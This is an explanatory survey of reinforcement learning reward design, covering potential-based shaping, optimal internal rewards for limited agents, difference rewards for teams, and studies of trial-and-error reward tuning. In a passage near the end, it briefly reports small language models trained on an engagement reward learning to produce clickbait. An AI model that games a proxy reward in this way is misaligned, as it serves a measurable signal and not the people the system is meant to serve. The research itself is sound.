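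Changing the starting values of a neural network is hard, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant instead. In a second grid experiment that used a distance-based hint, only agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps. The results were less reliable when every step had a reward of −1. With Q-values starting at 0, the matching shift was then −20. Because the potential returns to zero when an episode ends, ending it anywhere earned a hint of about 20. Some agents found the goal very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where time had once run out.

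Potentials have another weakness when steps are small. Suppose the corridor is longer and the agent stands 20 steps from the goal. A step forward earns a hint of 2.9, but a step away earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. With γ = 0.9, a step away earns a positive hint whenever the agent is more than nine steps from the goal. The hints still add up correctly over whole runs, but early in training an agent may favor whichever action it tried first.

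### Hints about actions

Sometimes a designer knows which action is good but not how promising each situation is. The potential can then depend on the action too, and *Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel as before, but the remaining term, −Φ(s₀, a₀), now depends on the agent's first action.

Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4, and the designer recommends left by giving it a potential of 3. The agent's learned Q-values approach 5 − 3 = 2 for left and 4 for right, so the recommendation makes it turn right. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action, which restores the values to 5 and 4.

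### Hints that change during training

A designer may want strong hints early on and weak ones later, or a potential that improves as the agent learns. The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change from step to step, provided the hint is

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s),

where Φ_old is the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φ_new the one in force when it arrives at s′. The agent leaves s′ under the same potential it arrived with, so the terms still cancel.

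Designers can easily miscalculate a hint when fading it out. Suppose the designer switches off the corridor's hint after the first step. The new potential is 0 everywhere, so the correct hint for that step is 0 − (−3) = 3, whether the agent moves or stands still. If the designer instead multiplies the old hint by a weight that drops from 1 to 0, the agent gets 1.2 for moving forward and 0.3 for standing still. No later step cancels the difference, so it could change which of two routes the agent chooses. Changing the potential only between runs avoids the problem, because each run then has a single fixed potential.

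In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing, action-dependent potential. They argued that it could not alter the best policy, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction that restored the guarantee also removed much of the method's benefit. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement does not change the reward. The advice affects only the choice of action, and its effect fades to zero, so under the method's conditions even misleading advice does no lasting harm.

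Novelty bonuses are another kind of changing hint. They reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and shrink as those situations become familiar. They don't normally have the potential-based form, so an agent may keep seeking novelty instead of finishing the task. One family of corrections subtracts each bonus before the run ends. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 two steps later requires a penalty of 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long runs and very rare rewards, earlier corrections of this sort did no better than exploring without a bonus. A later method, ADOPS, kept the bonus's benefit there. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus only where it would make a worse action look best. Its guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies.

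Practical learning systems add further complications. Many store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so a stored hint may come from an outdated potential. Bahrpeyma separates three ways of handling this:

- Keeping the hint as the agent originally received it preserves the cancellation along the original run, but the agent then learns from a mixture of old and new rewards.
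- Recalculating both halves of the hint with the current potential gives a valid fixed-potential problem, but the problem changes at every update.
- Recalculating only the arrival half destroys the cancellation.

The last mistake can bring back the loop in the corridor. Suppose the designer halves the potentials, and the program updates only the arrival half of each stored hint. The first step forward now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 3 = 2.1, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 = 0.65. Looping forever returns 14.1, while going straight to the goal returns 5.9. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the two legitimate options. Updating the potential rarely and emptying the buffer each time would reduce the problem, but it would throw away experience.

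Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training to keep their size steady, can change the weight of the hint relative to the original reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two separately. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can cause a worse problem by changing which behaviour is best. In the corridor, the three steps to the goal earn 1.2, 1.1 and 3 with the hint. Clipping reduces each to 1, giving a return of 2.71. Standing still earns 0.3 a step, which clipping doesn't change, and returns 3, so the agent now does best by never moving.

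Some systems use the agent's own current value estimates as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to invent one. This has sped up training on Atari games, and convergence proofs exist for small tables. The existing theorems don't cover neural networks with replay, where the estimates shape the reward that trains them. Other systems use gradients to learn how much weight to give a hint, based on its effect on the original reward. None of the additive methods that Bahrpeyma compares both chooses its hints by measured performance and guarantees that the best policies stay exactly the same.

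### Speed and soundness

The theorem concerns which policies are best and doesn't cover how soon an agent will find one. Some analyses prove that hints speed up learning, but only for particular kinds of hint and learner. Bahrpeyma also cites 2023 work in which Gupta and colleagues identified settings where potential-based hints substantially impaired performance. When training is limited, an agent might do better with a hint that lacks the theorem's guarantee, or with no hint at all.

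A potential-based hint also preserves every fault in the original reward. In Knox's example, a car scores 3 by driving until it crashes and 0 by staying parked. The hint adds the same amount to both returns, so driving until it crashes still scores 3 more. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient doesn't change either if all the ranked runs start in the same situation. A designer can use it to detect the faulty reward with or without the hint, but has to train agents both ways and compare them on the task measure to find out whether the hint helps.

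## Rewards that differ from the goal, for limited agents and teams

Potential-based hints leave the best policy unchanged, which is useful if the agent can eventually find that policy. Many agents can't, because they run out of time, remember too little or plan only a few steps ahead. The designer may get a better result from such an agent by training it on a reward with a different best policy.

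Most work on reward design treats a gap between the training reward and the designer's wishes as a mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models the agent's reward as a proxy that only approximates what the designer wants, because real preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In the work below, the designer knows the task measure and deliberately trains the agent on something else. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives people's fear of snakes as a natural parallel. Many people stay afraid even when told that a particular snake is harmless. This seemingly irrational fear may serve them better than judging each snake separately, because people are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill them.

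### The best reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, state the designer's choice as an optimisation problem. It has four ingredients: an agent A with its learning algorithm, a set R of candidate reward functions, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. The optimal reward is

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)],

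where h is the history of agent A learning from r in a randomly chosen environment, and E is the average over such histories.

The optimal reward is defined for a particular agent, so two agents with the same goal in the same world can have different optimal rewards. If R includes the designer's own per-step measure, the optimal reward in R does at least as well as that measure. But a search may miss the optimum, and the reward it finds could do worse.

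### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea on a 6 × 6 grid that later studies used to find out how well people choose rewards. Barriers with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, and its moves sometimes fail.

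Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat, so it can't just stay beside the food. Fitness increases by 1 for each step the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't increase it directly.

The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues gave each of the four combinations a value between −1 and 1, which produced 3,240 reward functions, and simulated whole lifetimes under each one. The agents used Q-learning, and each reward function got the best learning rate and amount of exploration from a coarse set of options. The winner was:

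| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious alternative, a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly even at its best value. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because it has no negative rewards. With penalties, Q-values that start close to 0 are too high, which encourages exploration. Allowing any two values, one for hungry and one for not hungry, helped, but many rewards that also depended on thirst did better still.

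The important difference is in the top row. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty than when it isn't. All the rewards that beat the best thirst-blind one had a penalty of this kind, and performance peaked at exactly 0.04. The useful range around the peak was narrow. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so at 0.04 a step it saves the agent about 0.4, which is less than it earns from one meal. Drinking is worth a detour, but food remains the main attraction. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, and it ate too little as a result. (In the bottom row, being thirsty earns more than not being thirsty, which looks odd, but Singh and colleagues set those cases aside because they were so infrequent.)

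Water helps in every environment, so the reward function can encourage drinking from the start, but the water's location varies, so each agent has to learn where it is. The successful agents ended up walking back and forth between the two corners.

The food-in-boxes search included a more extreme test. Food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness directly. The best reward for a hungry agent was −0.01 while one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was food in them, so they already knew how when it appeared, while agents with the best reward based on eating alone had to start learning then.

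### Rewards for short-sighted planners

Rewards can also compensate for limits other than time. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied agents with limited planning and perception. They gave these agents an internal reward, their term for a training reward that may differ from the designer's.

Their first agent is a bird on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are separate corridors, joined only at the left. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird sees everything and learns how its moves work, but it plans only d steps ahead, and the worm can be up to eight steps away. If only eating earns a reward, all actions look equally good whenever the worm is out of range, so the bird moves at random.

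Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird hadn't done recently:

internal reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5b, and one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9b. A short-sighted bird can plan for this bonus even when there is no worm in range, so it searches the corridors systematically. At some planning depths, the best mixture of the two terms did as well as planning two steps further ahead with the designer's reward, or better.

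In the second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see the worm until it was standing on it, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. Multiplying the average results per step by the length of a run gives these totals:

| Agent | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,200 |
| Reward for eating only | 2 |
| Best internal reward | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 23,100 |

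The bird with the designer's own reward did far worse than one moving at random, probably because it kept returning to places where it had found food, even though the next worm always appears somewhere else. In the best internal reward, the weight on doing something different was nearly seven times the weight on eating.

The right bonus depends on the agent's weakness. In another grid, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room, so its plans for crossing the room kept failing. With a penalty for entering places where its predictions had been wrong, it took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. Sorg and colleagues then used the same reward, with the same weights, in a grid where a fan blew the bird off course. It ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 under weights tuned for that grid and 34 under the designer's reward. The reward probably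 carried over so well because both grids confused the agent in similar ways.

Potential-based hints can't always replace such rewards. Sorg's thesis shows that for some limited planners, the best potential-based hint is worse than the best unrestricted reward.

### When the benefit disappears

If the agent's limits are the reason to use a different reward, the benefit should vanish when the limits do. The first bird experiment confirms this. With a planning depth of 8 or more, the bird could always see a path to the worm, and the designer's own reward was already optimal. A different reward helped at smaller depths, except at depth 0, where the agent does no planning and no reward could help.

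Training an unlimited agent on the designer's measure produces, by definition, the highest score any agent could get, so no other reward can produce a higher one. This holds only if the agent is unlimited in every respect, including perception and memory. The bird that couldn't see the worm had almost no limit on its planning and still gained enormously from an internal reward.

A reward that suits a weak agent can also hold back a stronger one. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait grid, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm past barriers to the pond without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for each lifetime length from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

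For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. At 26,000 steps the signs switched, and the best reward penalised worms. An agent with the shorter-life reward kept eating worms at a steady rate, and by step 26,000 an agent with the longer-life reward had overtaken it. The switching point also depended on the learning settings. The more random actions the agent took, the longer its life had to be before fishing was worthwhile.

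To test the designer's reward fairly, Sorg also tried adding different constants to it and used the best one for each lifetime. Adding a constant changes how the agent explores, but fish still earn more reward than worms. Under this reward, agents did not switch to fish until about 40,000 steps.

One response is to change the reward as the agent improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses one such scheme. Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random among five actions. The first reward penalises only the worst action, and the agent drops it. The next reward also penalises the second worst, and after four rounds only the best action is left. This requires the designer to know which actions are bad, and designers often don't.

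Searching for a reward also takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, accounted for this by making the agent learn its reward while it acted, using gradient methods among others. On a small foraging grid, dividing the computing time between planning and reward learning worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, spending all of it on planning for the designer's reward worked better.

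The method also worked on a much larger problem, the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on a full-size board. Learning a reward nearly doubled the computing time per move at the largest planning setting. Even so, given the same time per move, agents with learned rewards did better against a fixed opponent than agents that planned only to win.

### Why a shared reward teaches each member little

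A member of a team is also limited because it doesn't control, and often can't predict, what the others do. The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the team's score as its reward. No member can then gain at the team's expense, but each one has trouble telling whether its own action helped.

Suppose 100 agents each choose one of two actions, one right and one wrong, and the team's score is the number of right choices. If the agents choose at random, the other 99 choices give the score a standard deviation of about 5 points (√99/2). An agent that switches from the wrong action to the right one raises the score by only 1, so it has to try both actions many times to detect the difference.

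Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), proved that no clever algorithm can fully escape this problem. In a task like the one above with n agents, one trial can produce only n + 1 different scores. After m trials, an algorithm can have seen at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of scores, so it can't tell apart more cases than that, while there are 2ⁿ possible sets of right actions. In the worst case, a near-optimal policy therefore requires at least

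m = (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1)

trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. If each agent sees its own part of the score, the number of trials can grow only with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly affects just a few neighbours and the team explores enough.

But rewarding each member for its own part can set the members against each other. An example is a variant of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem, which Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (2001), used to study team rewards. Sixty agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. If y people come on a given night, their total enjoyment is

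φ(y) = y × e^(−y/3),

so each person enjoys the evening less as the bar fills up. The team's score is the total over the week.

If each agent's reward is its own enjoyment, agents will leave crowded nights for quieter ones until eight or nine people attend every night, and the team will score about 3.5. The highest possible score is about 6.6, with three people on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. An agent in that crowd could enjoy itself more by moving, but it would make another night less enjoyable for the people already there.

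### Rewarding each member for the difference it makes

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to reward each member with the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that member:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i).

They call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. Later work usually calls it the difference reward. The second term doesn't depend on what member i does, so any change in i's action changes Dᵢ and the team's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that the other members cause.

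A smaller version of the bar problem shows both effects. Suppose the agent has to choose between Monday, when five other people go, and Tuesday, when two go. Another six people split evenly between Wednesday and Thursday in some weeks, and all go on Wednesday in other weeks.

| Agent's choice | Team score, six split evenly | Team score, six together | Difference reward, either week |
|---|---|---|---|
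| Monday | 4.05 | 2.65 | −0.13 |
| Tuesday | 4.26 | 2.86 | 0.08 |

Tuesday is better by 0.21 in every column. But if the agent tries Monday in an even week and Tuesday in an uneven one, the team score falls from 4.05 to 2.86, so Tuesday looks much worse. The difference reward is higher for Tuesday than for Monday in both weeks.

The difference reward also keeps the full-size bar at its best arrangement. An agent in the crowd of 42 contributes almost nothing, so its difference reward is about 0. If it moved to a night with three people, its reward would be φ(4) − φ(3) = −0.05, so it has no reason to move.

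In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations of 60 agents over 500 weeks, teams trained on the shared score did poorly, while teams with the difference reward quickly reached a good score. The shared score worked adequately in small teams but did worse as the teams grew. Their related paper, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compares the shared score to stock options, which motivate staff better in a small company than in a large one, where nobody can see their own effect on the share price.

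Performance also depends on which score the designer subtracts. Wolpert and Tumer tried replacing the member with an average one instead of removing it, as if a seventh of a person had come each night. This brought the team close to the best possible score. Replacing the member with one who came every night worked about as badly as the shared score, even though the resulting reward was just as well aligned with the team's goal.

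The difference reward can also reduce communication. An agent at the bar only needs to know how many people came on its own night, whereas the team score requires attendance figures for the whole week. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) makes the same point about data networks, where a shared reward would require sending every router the entire network's throughput at every step.

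However, a well-aligned reward doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Suppose two robots score 1 if they lift a sofa together and 0 otherwise. While neither is lifting, a robot that tries alone gets a difference reward of 0, the same as for doing nothing. The robots can stay stuck there because the reward reflects changes by one member at a time. The designer also needs to calculate the team's score without each member, which is easy for a bar but may be hard when the score is measured on a real system.

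### Learned rewards for a team

The difference reward depends on the team's task and doesn't account for how well each member can plan. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the optimal reward problem to teams in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*. They looked for the set of individual rewards that leads to the highest team score. Each agent learned its own reward while acting and couldn't communicate with the others.

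In their Food-Shelter grid, two agents share a shelter that breaks with a probability of 0.3 at each step. Food appears at the end of one of five corridors and moves to another when an agent collects it. The team earns 1 for each item of food and loses points while the shelter is broken, so ideally one agent forages while the other repairs the shelter. Each agent knows how the environment works but has to predict its partner's actions from past behaviour, and it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

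Each agent's reward was the team's reward plus a weighted bonus for visiting places the agent hadn't been to recently. In most of 100 runs, one agent learned a slightly positive weight, which encouraged it to explore and find food, while the other learned a slightly negative weight, which kept it near the shelter. Given the same computing time, these teams scored far higher than teams that used only the team's reward. Teams did slightly worse when both agents had to share one learned reward than when their rewards could differ.

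Liu and colleagues then let the agents stay still, which is useful for the repairer but not for the forager. In one setting, the forager wasted 1,113 steps standing still when it had only the team's reward, compared with 185 when it had its own learned reward.

In a second task, two agents had to corner a fleeing prey. The task had no natural division of labour, and the agents usually learned similar rewards. The shared learned reward did best, probably because there was only one weight to learn, but both kinds of learned reward beat the team's reward alone.

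Both tasks involved only two agents, so they don't show how well the method handles the large teams that difference rewards were designed for. Planning depth had the same effect as it did for single agents. In Food-Shelter, agents that could plan far enough ahead divided the work at least as well with only the team's reward as with learned rewards.

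## Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers still run the outer loop by hand, guessing some weights and adjusting them after each training run, rather than calculating difference rewards or searching through thousands of candidates. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent". The name plays on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Programs can now run the same loop, with a language model proposing each new reward.

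Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot starts with +10 for a delivery and −5 for each bump, and the robot learns to stay still. With −0.1 per bump, it delivers but runs into shelves. With −1, it behaves well enough, so the designer stops tuning. The −1 is a number that happened to work with this robot's learning algorithm, learning rate and length of training, not a measure of how bad a bump is.

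In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said by trial and error. The driving researchers had told Knox and colleagues the same thing.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues studied how trial-and-error tuning affects the reward. They borrowed the term overfitting from ordinary machine learning, where a model that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones. For a reward, the examples are learning contexts, each a combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment.

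Let M(r, D) be the average task measure of agents that learn from reward r across a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a few contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider range of contexts that D₁ comes from. For example, suppose reward A leads to scores of 90, 20 and 10 with three algorithms, and reward B leads to 70, 65 and 60. A is better with the first algorithm, but B averages 65 and A only 40, so A is overfitted to the first algorithm.

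A team that will only ever use one agent loses nothing by tuning the reward to it, and Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward as the best one for a particular agent. Tuning causes problems when the team changes its algorithm, or when researchers use the reward to compare algorithms. For example, if a team tunes its reward while its algorithm includes a new component, then removes the component to see how much it helped, performance may fall only because the reward suited the complete algorithm.

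### Testing 5,196 rewards

To test how much the learning context matters, Booth and colleagues used a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid, where an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the task measure was again the number of steps without hunger. They built reward functions by giving each combination of hunger and thirst one of nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped those that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196.

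For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. A reward therefore scored well only if agents learned from it quickly. They repeated this with three discount factors and two learning rates.

Some rewards worked in one context and failed in another. One such reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it avoided hunger for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. These figures are averages over 1,000 repeats, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

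The best reward also changed with the discount factor. At 0.99, it was 0.5 for every step without hunger and −0.05 for every step with hunger, regardless of thirst. At 0.5, it was 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0 when the agent was only thirsty, and −1 whenever the agent was hungry.

Booth and colleagues then compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three common algorithms that train neural networks. Training one of these agents took between 3 and 11 minutes, so they tested only 107 rewards. Experts had written all 107, and each encoded the task correctly in the easier layouts of the grid.

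To compare whole rankings of rewards, they used the formula behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which gives about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
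| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.12 means that two rankings put 56% of pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The discount factor results mix two effects, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best as well as how easily the agent learns it. The learning rate affects only the learning, and agreement across learning rates was just as weak. The figures for algorithms are less precise, since they are based on 107 rewards and each figure could easily be off by 0.1.

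Some of the disagreement is also noise. In the first ten runs, one reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger out of a million under DDQN, and 107 under A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large but had roughly halved, probably because a search for the biggest gap also picks out the luckiest and unluckiest runs.

PPO and A2C were the only pair of algorithms with the same best reward. That reward was the task measure itself, which is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues' Q-learning agents had done very poorly with a reward of that form on their version of the grid.

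Two rewards that rank runs very similarly may still train agents of different quality. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* took two rewards that had produced poor racing agents and adjusted their weights until each reward correlated almost perfectly with a good one. Agents retrained on the adjusted rewards could still perform worse than those trained on the good reward.

Sometimes the exact weights in a reward matter much less. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) covers simulated arms moved by muscles. In a task where the arm had to react to a choice, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% accuracy, though larger weights slowed training. The weight on distance could vary about a thousandfold with hardly any effect. Both results held only when the reward left out muscular effort. When effort was included, the balance between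 the weights mattered, and too large an effort penalty made the arm fail the task.

### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities and had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. All but one were students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 one.

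Participants tried about four rewards each. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task measure, but 97% of participants added hints anyway.

To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each one from a complete model of the grid. Any failure therefore came from the participant's reward and discount factor, not from poor learning. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of participants had a reward whose best policy did the task as well as possible, compared with only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53%, or 16 people, had unknowingly written a reward for a different task.

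The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, agents trained with one or more of the algorithms did better on a discarded reward than on the final choice, spending at least 20,000 more steps without hunger, or 4 more per 200-step episode.

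This test is looser than the formal definition. It leaves out how the rewards compared under the participant's own algorithm and settings, and the discarded reward has to do better with only one of three algorithms. The 68% is therefore better read as the share of people who discarded a reward that would have served another learner better. Some differences were very large. One participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger under DDQN, compared with about 1,000 for the final choice.

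### Judging each step by itself

The participants talked aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts to find out where the invalid rewards came from. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up over time.

One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of individual states seems reasonable.

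The total reward from a single trip shows why. Food and water can be nine steps apart on the small grid, and thirst returns after about ten steps on average. Without discounting, the walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and one meal earns 1. If thirst then returns, the walk back adds −9, and the total for the 19 steps is −5.3. An agent that spends those 19 steps at the water earns 17 × 0.3 − 2 = 3.1, even if it is thirsty for two of them.

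Knox and Stone found in 2015 that non-experts make the same mistake when they train an agent by giving it rewards by hand. So the mistake doesn't seem to come from a lack of technical knowledge. These participants knew that the algorithm maximises a sum, but most didn't use that knowledge when choosing the reward values.

The study covers one small environment with a known task measure. Professional engineers with months to work might do better, but they would also face harder problems than choosing four numbers, often without an agreed measure to check the result against.

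### Is the objective the main obstacle to deployment?

Reward design, which experts struggle with even on a 4 × 4 grid, might be the main thing that keeps learning agents out of practical use. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) offers some support for this, though it relies on judgement from experience and lists unclear or conflicting rewards as only one of nine obstacles. According to the paper, much of the work of deployment goes into formulating the reward, because the owners of a system often have no clear picture of what they want. Once an agent improves one metric, the owners discover others they also need to protect.

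*RLNVR* (2025) briefly describes this kind of tuning for small language models trained on real-world signals such as audience engagement. The first reward counted only engagement, and the models learned to produce clickbait. The second added penalties that were too harsh. The third balanced several criteria, and training became stable. Besides tuning the reward, the developers had to fit training into about 2 GB of memory. They recommend human reviews and side-by-side tests of each version of the reward.

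Problems with the reward were the most common challenge in a survey of 65 practitioners reported in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023). Of those surveyed, 86% had run into them, compared with 83% for the environment, 80% for the learning settings and 75% for framing the problem. The gap between reward and environment is about two people. The list of challenges had no separate entries for the cost of data, exploration or transfer from simulation, so the survey doesn't show how reward compares with them.

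Morovati and colleagues found a different pattern in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, where 29% of the relevant posts were about understanding basic concepts and 15% were about using software libraries. They suggest that experienced developers no longer need to ask about the basics and struggle more to find good solutions to particular problems.

The best measurements of rival obstacles come from Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They took four simulated control tasks and added several mild problems at once. Actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors were noisy and occasionally stuck or dropped out, the physics varied between episodes, and the observations included extra dimensions. The agents coped well with each mild problem alone.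 The table gives the scores, out of about 1,000, for a strong algorithm called D4PG:

| Task | No added problems | Mild problems together | Medium problems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 |
| Humanoid walker | 934 | 103 | 1 |

The rewards arrived late but still measured the same thing, so an agent can fail almost completely even when its objective is good. A second algorithm's score on the humanoid fell from 788 to about 1 with only the mild problems present.

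Many real systems are also too slow, fragile or expensive for an agent to practise on, so the agent has to learn from records of an earlier controller. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave D4PG only such records, it learned none of the four tasks, even without the added problems. An algorithm designed to learn from fixed records learned two of the tasks reasonably well.

Exploration is also harder on a real system, because every experiment has consequences. Operators run as few experiments as they can, so their records cover only a small part of what could happen.

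The researchers also changed the simulated physics after training, for example by lengthening the pole, and in many cases the trained agent failed completely. An agent that moves from a simulator to a real machine faces a similar change.

These results don't show that the reward is a minor problem. In the same simulations, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied how much of the reward came from obeying safety limits rather than from the task. More weight on the limits quickly reduced violations, but too much ruined performance on the task. None of these experiments compares a badly chosen reward with another problem, such as a shortage of data, on the same system. The researchers also chose how severe to make each problem, so the size of a drop in performance doesn't show how often that problem stops a real project.

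The obstacles also affect each other. Designers often add hints to the reward because the agent explores badly, so some of the time they spend on the reward goes to making up for poor exploration. Every revised reward needs another training run, which is quick in a grid world but may take months on a factory line.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests that in projects that reach production, companies usually let the agent control one narrow part of an existing system, where decisions repeat often and produce plenty of data, and keep the surrounding controller in place. Data and risk therefore seem to help decide which projects go ahead at all. Choosing the objective is one of the most common difficulties, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. Unlike a shortage of data, a wrong objective can't be fixed with more training, because the agent would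 still be learning the wrong task.

### A procedure for changing a reward

Trial and error is hard to avoid, but designers can do it more carefully. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward once to state the problem and again as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The designer writes the first definition, the task measure, before training and doesn't adjust it to make an agent look better. If the owners discover that it left something out, the designer issues a new version and rescores the earlier agents.

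Designers should state a reason for each change to the training reward. About half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study named an error at least once before changing their reward. One realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply on the walk back to the water. Other changes were closer to guesses. Before training again, the designer can add up the new reward over a few whole runs, including one in which the agent does nothing useful. This would have shown that the agent could earn reward by drinking for ever.

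*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes keeping a changelog of such decisions. In its imagined example, self-driving cars smooth out stop-and-go traffic at a motorway exit. The log records a longer planning horizon, new measures for oversight, and complaints from people affected by the system, so that a later engineer can see why the reward was designed as it was.

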